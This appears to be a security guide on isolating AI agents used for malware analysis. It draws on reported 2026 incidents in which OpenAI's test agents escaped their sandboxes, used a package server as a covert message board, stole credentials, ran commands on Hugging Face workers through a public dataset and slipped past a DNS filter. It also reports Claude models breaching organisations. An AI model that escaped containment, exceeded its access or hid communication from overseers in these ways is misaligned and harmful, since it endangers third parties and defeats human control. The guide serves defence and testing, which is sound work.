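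OpenAI had also seen signs of the wider problem. On 27 June, responders traced a scan of the internal network to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that in late May an internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board, and the company had not yet understood what these events meant for containment.

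On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's storage, and used them to become administrators again. Agents then gained control of an OpenAI research cluster (a group of machines managed together) and read 956 secrets from the company's cloud store. This activity set off the alert that exposed OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach, though it played no part in the breach itself.

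### Production credentials beside strangers' datasets

Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, and machines called production workers automatically open and process the files. The workers were therefore in the same position as CodeRabbit's server, which handled strangers' code while it had access to passwords.

The agents attacked from outside OpenAI's network as well as from inside it. They took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online without a login, and used it as a base. They also found 14 Hugging Face user credentials with upload permission that somebody had left in a public dataset.

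Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists two flaws in how the workers loaded datasets. One let a dataset read files on the worker, including secrets in the worker's environment, and the other let it run code there. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 production workers.

The rest of the damage depended on what a worker could reach. Within 13 hours of first running code on a worker, the agents had administrator or host-level access in several clusters. They collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases, the company's private network and its messaging platform, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They opened a draft pull request in one repository, which triggered the build system to run their code even though nobody merged it. They exchanged commands and results with the captured workers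 through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, so a network rule that allowed workers to contact that site would not have stopped this traffic.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a post on an independent blog, points out that nearly every step after the first foothold used a credential the systems accepted or a permission somebody had already granted. If the workers had held no credentials and had no route to the internal network or the cloud's metadata service, the same two flaws would have exposed little beyond the datasets being processed.

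Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents reached customer content in only five datasets. In Schneier's copy of the timeline, the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes a firmer version, in which the five datasets held the solutions.

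Hugging Face's security team cut network access on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. It also shows how little OpenAI knew about what its agents had done outside its own systems.

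### The repairs and their state in November 2026

| What failed at OpenAI | Repair | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes could reach a server with internet access | OpenAI cut them off from Artifactory and then removed it from the environment | Frontier models now train without live internet access |
| Separate runs shared a credential and a place to write | OpenAI removed the credential from new runs, and later the server | Test agents still found a hidden channel through a shared processor |
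| Agents took control of the machine beneath their container | Every job must run in a microVM | Test agents also escaped from virtual machines, through flaws that OpenAI says it has fixed |
| Agents found a way round the outbound network controls | OpenAI is adding separate barriers at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster | A research model got past a name-lookup filter on 20 September |
| Runs continued after warnings | A central control can stop a model's output | OpenAI reports that it works within 35 seconds |

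The September escape is the best evidence on whether the new barriers were sufficient. OpenAI had promised two independent layers of network isolation in its August report, yet one weak filter let a model contact an outside chatbot. *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers, either of which would have prevented that access.

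To be independent, layers must also have different exceptions. If the sandbox and cluster rules both allow traffic to the same package server, an agent that exploits a flaw in that server gets past both. A team should list the exceptions in every layer and look for any that match.

In September, a monitor flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop had failed. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room itself becomes unavailable, the output of the most capable research models also stops. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that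 the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each research job having its own off switch.

The 35 seconds start when a person or system gives the instruction, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. Stopping the model doesn't stop programs it has already started. At Hugging Face, a script on the captured workers checked for new commands every five seconds and could have kept running without the model. A malware team needs to be able to switch off the sandbox and its network as well as the agent.

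Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its laboratories. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes tasks that concern the models' behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring, but no test of the network barriers.

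Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Its 16 July disclosure does not mention moving dataset processing away from production credentials, the change that would matter most if somebody found a third flaw. The later timeline lists narrow trust boundaries, short-lived credentials and blocked access to cloud metadata as priorities, so the company may have done some of this since.

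### Other tests with an unexpected connection

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* calls the July breach the first in a series of reports of AI misbehaviour from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic disclosed its own case on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

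The exercise that Irregular reported to OpenAI had the same kind of fault, and its models could reach a real website without defeating a barrier. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox before each run would probably have revealed such a mistake, but it would not have revealed the route through Artifactory, which appeared only when an agent exploited a flaw in a permitted server.

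Nobody has published a reliable count of such incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that agents escaped test environments at least 80 times. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Neither figure gives a rate of failure, because the first is an allegation and the second is a count of organisations.

### Was it an ordinary security failure?

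Several security writers think the AI drew attention away from familiar mistakes. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* traces the whole breach to the machines that processed datasets. (RCE is remote code execution, which means running code on somebody else's machine.) SANS Internet Storm Center says the lasting lessons are not new, and recommends isolating whatever executes code and limiting the credentials that machines hold.

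Hugging Face's timeline supports much of this. In the passages that skybrian quotes, the company says a capable human could have found and exploited the same weaknesses, and that the difference was the volume of attempts. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere.

A team can no longer assume that an obscure weakness is safe because nobody would have the patience to find it. Suppose each path an attacker tries has a 1 in 5,000 chance of working. A person who tries 50 paths has about a 1% chance of finding at least one that works, while an agent that tries 17,600 has about a 97% chance. These figures only illustrate the effect of volume, because the real actions in the breach were not independent attempts and many were routine steps.

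"Misconfiguration" also poorly describes what happened at OpenAI. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory unknown to its maker, so correct settings and quick patching would not have been enough. The earlier mistake was a design that let agents trained to break into software connect to a complicated server with internet access.

OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first statement, and later described it as a warning shot for the world. OpenAI has a commercial reason to stress its models' abilities. In the first statement, it also invited security teams to apply for access to its models, and its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a product announced on 5 November. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the breach announcement was "very obviously" publicity first and an admission second.

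Others in the argument also have interests. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences. His company, which hosts open models, also advises defenders to keep a capable model on their own machines, as it had needed one when commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* criticises people who play down the breach and discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

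These interests are a reason to discount the adjectives, but the main facts are better supported. Hugging Face compared the agents' logs with records from its own systems, and it had described an autonomous attacker before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI's report also includes details that reflect badly on the company, such as the decision to let the run continue on 27 June. However, the two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

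OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards, so the incident may not show much about agents in normal use. The company reports that its production instructions and control software can reduce attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold in the same test. That is encouraging for ordinary coding agents, but a malware team should rely less on these safeguards, because its agents read hostile text and it may need models that accept security work others refuse. The test also contained many tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent analyzing malware may face a similarly impossible task when a sample cannot run without its author's server.

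### Does such a test need a full air gap?

An air-gapped system has no network connection to anything outside it, so people bring data in and take results out by a separate, controlled method, such as a disk. OpenAI has not gone this far. Its models train on stored copies of web material, in what the company calls an "offline world", but Exame notes that the infrastructure keeps the connections it needs to operate.

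The escapes since May support using a complete physical gap. Agents got out through one package server, then through its replacement, and in September through name lookups. Each environment was supposed to restrict internet access, but a supporting service provided a way round. A physical gap would also block escapes through services that nobody thought to list. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI does not claim its environments are impossible to breach.

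The main argument against an air gap is that it makes the system harder to operate. A large model runs on many machines, and staff have to start jobs, collect results, install security updates and watch what the agents do. A remote off switch also needs a connection. If staff have to carry updates in by hand, known flaws may stay unpatched longer, and the disks can bring malware in or take secrets out. An air gap also doesn't separate the agents inside it, so it would not by itself have prevented the message board.

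Companies training frontier models may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a complete gap. There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether OpenAI's overlapping barriers are an adequate substitute, because they had been in full use for less than two months when OpenAI described them in November. The case for a gap is much stronger for detonating a malware sample, because the machine doesn't need a model, a package server or an internet connection.

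The reading and preparing agents cannot have a complete gap, because their control loops need a connection to a model.

### Should packages arrive as read-only files?

OpenAI gave its sandboxes a server only because the agents needed to install packages. An operator could instead choose the packages beforehand and attach them to each sandbox as read-only files. Agents would then have no shared server to attack, no credential to misuse and nowhere to leave messages for other runs. They would also lack the route to the internet that OpenAI's agents used in July.

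A cache is less safe than a folder of files because it is a service that answers requests and can forward them, which a folder cannot do. In May, some OpenAI agents that had permission to use a web cache for reading sent write requests through it and created a repository on Hugging Face.

Choosing the right packages is difficult because tasks vary, a full copy of a registry is large, and old copies may contain flaws that a newer version fixes. A missing item can also provoke the behaviour the operator wants to prevent. The message board began with a request for a missing file, and OpenAI's report describes another agent attacking the package server after network restrictions made its task impossible.

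As a workable compromise, the agent can ask a program outside the sandbox for a package on the approved list and then stop. The program attaches the package to a fresh sandbox. The agent loses a few minutes and any temporary work the operator has not saved. If the package is not on the list, the agent should be able to report that it cannot finish, and the operator should accept that as a valid result.

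A harmful package can still attack the sandbox when the agent installs it from read-only files, so the sandbox must stay isolated. In the date-formatting example, the store already supplies fixed copies, so a live package server would add a shared service without helping the team decide whether version 3.1.5 steals keys.

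## How can a team check that the separation holds, and what does it cost?

In 2026, the testing company Irregular wrongly believed that its sandbox was offline. A team can catch such mistakes by turning its design into statements that a small program could prove false. For example, a single reply from a production address would disprove "No process in the execution sandbox can reach a production address", whereas "The sandbox is secure" is too vague to test.

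| Statement | Test | When | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No process in the execution sandbox can reach a production address | A program inside tries a list of production servers, the package server and the cloud metadata address | Before every run | Any reply, or any of this traffic outside the sandbox |
| No name lookup leaves the sandbox | The program looks up a random name under a domain that the team owns | Before every run | The name appears in the log of the domain's server |
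| The sandbox starts without real credentials | The program compares environment variables and settings folders with an approved list | Before every run | Anything that is not on the list |
| Nobody can take a key out of a sandbox | The team leaves a different decoy key in each sandbox and watches for attempts to use it | All the time | Any attempt |
| Text from a sample cannot reach the preparing agent | The team submits a harmless package containing a marked test instruction | Weekly | The mark appears in the preparing agent's task |
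| Nothing survives from one task to the next | One run leaves marked files wherever it can write, and the next run searches for them | Weekly | The second run finds a mark |
| The apply system accepts only the approved patch | The team changes one character after approval | Monthly | The system applies the patch |
| Each network barrier works alone | In a test copy, the team switches off one barrier and repeats the connection tests | Monthly | A connection gets out |

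These intervals are only a starting point. The team should also repeat every test after any change to the snapshot, the network rules, the model or the agent's tools, because an update that looks harmless can reopen a route.

### Running the tests

*RecreationWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild an application from its running interface, so an agent that found the original source code could copy it. Before each attempt, a check uses the agent's own restricted account to test the isolation. If the check fails, the researchers treat the run as invalid instead of just lowering the model's score. A malware team should be as strict and leave the sample unrun until somebody has found the fault.

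An ordinary program should run the tests, not the agent. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* describes a free tool that runs inside a sandbox and lists what it can reach from there. To test a coding agent's sandbox, the user asks the agent to start the tool, but ControlPlane says the tool does not yet handle an agent that rewrites the output. For the most important claims, the team should rely on evidence from outside the sandbox, such as the firewall's log.

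The tests also need to check what the sandbox reveals by accident. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK AI Security Institute placed the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of the research timeline. Malware could use similar clues to stay inactive on a security team's machine. The team can search each snapshot for the company's name, staff names and internal addresses.

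Connection tests find open routes, but they will not find an unknown flaw in a service that the sandbox is allowed to use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four other countries, recommends regularly assessing an agent's ability to bypass its safeguards. A team could ask an agent to look for a way out of a copy of the environment that contains no samples, secrets or company code.

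### Decoy keys and harmless samples

A decoy key looks real but grants no access, and the service that issued it alerts the team when someone tries to use it. Each sandbox should have a different decoy so that the team can tell which boundary failed. If a package tries the decoy from inside the detonation machine, the alert shows how the package behaves, and the separation still holds. An attempt to use that key from anywhere else means that the key has left the machine.

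Decoys can miss a theft, because a thief who never tries the key triggers no alert and a careful one may recognise a fake. An overeager agent may also find the decoy while looking for a way to finish its task, which is useful to know but doesn't prove an attack.

For the test package, the team can write a README that asks automated reviewers to report the package as harmless and to repeat an unusual phrase. The team should count how often the reading agent obeys, as a measure of how the model handles such instructions, and separately record whether the phrase reaches the preparing agent. If it does, the separation has failed, and the team should stop work until it has repaired the converter.

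Measuring how often a model obeys malicious instructions takes many trials. If it obeys none in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 such trials. A boundary test usually needs only one trial per configuration, because a firewall rule treats the same connection the same way each time.

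### How often will hostile text succeed?

Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 were roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If the 100 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 = 9.5%

Rounding could fully explain why attackers who adapt did worse than this. A single-attempt rate of 0.055% rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.4% after 100 independent attempts. Alternatively, some test scenarios may have been much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts would then succeed mostly in scenarios where an earlier attempt would already have succeeded, and add little in the rest.

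Suppose a team receives 200 samples a year that contain text aimed at its agent. The table estimates how many will mislead it.

| Who wrote the text | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every author makes one attempt | 0.2 | 18% |
| Ten authors make 100 adaptive attempts, the others make one | 0.7–0.8 | 50–55% |
| Every author makes 100 adaptive attempts | 10–12 | Almost certain |

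Ten determined authors matter more than the other 190 combined. They don't each have to send the team 100 samples, because they can practise on their own copy of an agent that uses the same model and submit only the version that worked. That version may work less well against the team's agent if its instructions and tools are different.

Anthropic's figures come from a general test of prompt injection rather than from malware analysis, and newer models may resist better. Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts on each newer Claude model, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. A team should therefore expect, at best, some false reports every few years, and should keep doing the installation run even for packages that the agent calls harmless.

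### Why two layers can fail together

Teams often add a second barrier in case the first one fails. The chance that both fail is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose each barrier has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the second barrier still has a 1% chance of failing when the first fails, so both fail with a probability of 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years. Now suppose half of each barrier's failures come from the same flaw, such as one in a package server that both allow. The second barrier then fails about half the time when the first does, so both fail with a probability of about 0.5%, or once in 200 years, which is 50 times as often.

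Improving one barrier hardly helps in this case. If the team removed every cause of failure in the first barrier other than the shared exception, P(A) would fall to 0.5%, but P(B given A) would rise to 100%, so the product would still be 0.5%. A third barrier with the same exception would add nothing. The team has to remove the exception, or at least protect it in some other way.

ASD's ACSC suggests having redundant agents check each other's outputs, but if the agents share a model, the second check catches far fewer errors than you would expect from their individual error rates.

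### The 2026 agent sandbox taxonomy

Sandbox buyers have had no common way to compare products, since "sandboxed" can mean anything from a container to a read-only folder. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes a scoring system with seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and observability (a record of what the agent did).

Each layer receives a strength score from 0 to 4. The table shows what the scores mean for the network.

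| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | An open internet connection |
| 1 | Cooperative: the program can ignore the rule | A proxy setting that a program may bypass |
| 2 | Enforced by separate software, which an operator can reconfigure | A proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3 | Enforced by the kernel, with no way to loosen the rule during the session | A kernel-level network filter |
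| 4 | Structural: the thing to protect or attack is absent | No network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely the operator can set the rules. The cloud sandbox E2B gets 4 for compute isolation because it uses microVMs, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in environment variables. Separate scores let a buyer see that a sandbox with a strong virtual machine may still leave keys exposed.

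*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* scores the type of mechanism, not how well it is built. Its detailed rules give an outside credential broker a 4 because the key never enters the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes also kept the key outside the sandbox when its broker could send real keys to an attacker. The rules treat data theft as "addressed" if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Claude Cowork would probably have met that standard before its January 2026 leak, because the standard ignores the second score, which rates how precise the network controls are.

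The taxonomy can also overrate combined products, because it takes the higher strength score at each layer and doesn't lower it for flaws the products share or mistakes in how they are connected. It deliberately excludes prompt injection and the agent's judgement, so a malware team could have high scores throughout and still act on a false verdict.

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, praises the strength scale but names two other gaps. No layer covers the response after containment fails, such as using an off switch or replacing credentials. The observability score also doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. He tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public disclosures and mostly could not, though he put its network boundary at about 2.

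The taxonomy describes its version 1.0 as "pending community review". According to TechRadar, its 26 product scores come almost entirely from documentation. The project offers a test program that can check claims from inside a sandbox, and a team can use it to detect configuration changes. But the program cannot detect monitoring on the host, and it gives no score for credentials when it finds none, even though finding none is the result a malware team wants. Nobody seems to have shown that sandboxes with higher scores suffer fewer escapes.

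*AI Sandboxes* (2026) proposes a different framework, with five ratings (strong, moderate, weak, absent and unclear) instead of numerical scores, which would suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. For containment, a strong rating requires a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene. That standard suits a malware team better than numerical scores, although the scores are still a useful checklist for choosing a product.

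### What to record and who may stop a run

A company's usual security software cannot see inside a virtual machine, as Anthropic's Cowork customers found, so a team should collect these records outside the sandbox:

- **From the host:** when each machine started and stopped, which snapshot it used, and which files and programs the sample opened.
- **From the network gateway:** every attempted connection and name lookup, including those that the gateway refused.
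- **From the agent's control loop:** each tool request and its result, with the versions of the model and instructions.
- **From the credential broker and apply system:** who asked for what, and whether the system agreed.

ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents no write access to logs and comparing an agent's reports with independent monitoring. If the agent reports that it opened three files and the host recorded 300, someone should investigate the discrepancy before the next run. The logs may also contain hostile text from the sample, so an agent that summarises them needs the same limits as the reading agent.

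Some events should stop a run automatically, such as a reply from a production address or an attempt to use a decoy key. For everything else, any analyst on duty should be able to stop a run without asking permission. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after an alert had led them to the agents' activity. Stopping a malware run by mistake wastes a few minutes, so it makes sense to require approval only for restarting.

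The person who stops a run should cut the network first, then pause the sample's machine so that investigators can examine it, and finally stop the agent and revoke any tokens. The team can run a monthly drill with a harmless sample to measure how long each step takes, from the first alert to the last program stopping.

### What the separation costs

Computing is probably a small part of the cost. If a team detonates 200 samples a week and each takes five minutes, including installation and clean-up, the work takes about 17 hours on one machine. Running every sample under three conditions takes 50 hours, so one machine is still enough.

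People's time is more expensive. Reviewing each of the 200 weekly reports for ten minutes would take 33 hours, almost a full-time job. If only one report in five needs a person, that drops below seven hours. The delay for an urgent sample also depends more on when somebody can read the report than on how fast a sandbox starts.

When context is lost between the agents, analysts may also have to spend time carrying facts across by hand. The team can record these cases and add a fixed field for any fact that comes up repeatedly. Each new field gives an attacker slightly more room to pass information across, so yes-or-no fields are best.

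After the system works, someone still has to update snapshots, remove old entries from allowlists, patch the hypervisor and revise the tests as the company's network changes. Tests that use last year's list of production addresses will miss a route to a server installed last week.

A sandbox also does nothing for people who don't use it. In the survey by Prasakis, 35 of 68 people who used coding agents had never used a sandbox for them. About 60% of those 35 had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting everything up from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files.

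Prasakis recruited respondents through his own professional and university contacts and treats their answers as an informal signal. Still, the answers suggest that many people need a sandbox that is already set up more than they need a better one. A malware team can make the sandbox the default by installing the usual analysis tools in it and automatically sending every suspicious attachment there. The team should not respond to complaints about file sharing by connecting the analyst's own folders to the sandbox.

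### What official guidance says

The most detailed official advice discussed here is the joint guidance from six agencies that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. It supports much of the division between reading, running and changing. ASD's ACSC recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", short-lived credentials, and human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

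Under the same guidance, organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Reading a malware sample in an empty sandbox can count as low-risk, because a misled agent has little to damage, though its verdict still matters. Preparing a fix is harder to justify, because the agent sees the company's source code. A cautious team could start by using agents only to read samples, and have people write the fixes until the team's tests have passed for some months.

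According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and separating its execution from supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly. According to DIGIT, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded beforehand the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work.

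The US standards institute NIST has less to offer so far. In its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, renamed in October 2026, NIST plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but the project page has an outline only for predictive AI, which is a different use. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, lists the top ten risks for agentic applications in 2026. TechRadar describes the list as a useful high-level checklist that was never meant to score a particular sandbox.

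### A minimum arrangement for a small team

A team of two or three people can start with five parts:

1. A spare computer with no company logins, on a separate network, runs the sandboxes for samples.
2. One agent reads and runs each sample in a fresh virtual machine without a network connection. The agent's control loop stays outside that machine.
3. A short program turns the findings into a form with fixed fields. A second agent, in another sandbox without credentials, uses the form to write a fix.
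4. A person reads the patch and applies it with a login that neither agent can reach.
5. A start-up script runs the first three tests in the table of statements and refuses to continue if one fails. Each sandbox has a decoy key, and everybody on the team knows how to cut the network.

The team can add protection as its samples become more dangerous.

| Samples | What to add |
|---|---|
| Packages that a scanner flagged | Nothing beyond the minimum |
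| Confirmed malware | Separate sandboxes for reading and running, a simulated network, and recording from outside the machine |
| Samples that address the model or target the company | A person who checks the evidence for every verdict, and a second reading by a different model |
| Malware that spreads by itself or may escape a virtual machine | A physically disconnected computer, with tools installed beforehand and a full reinstallation after each run |

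In the last case, no agent can take part while the sample runs, so someone has to carry the record out for an agent to read later.
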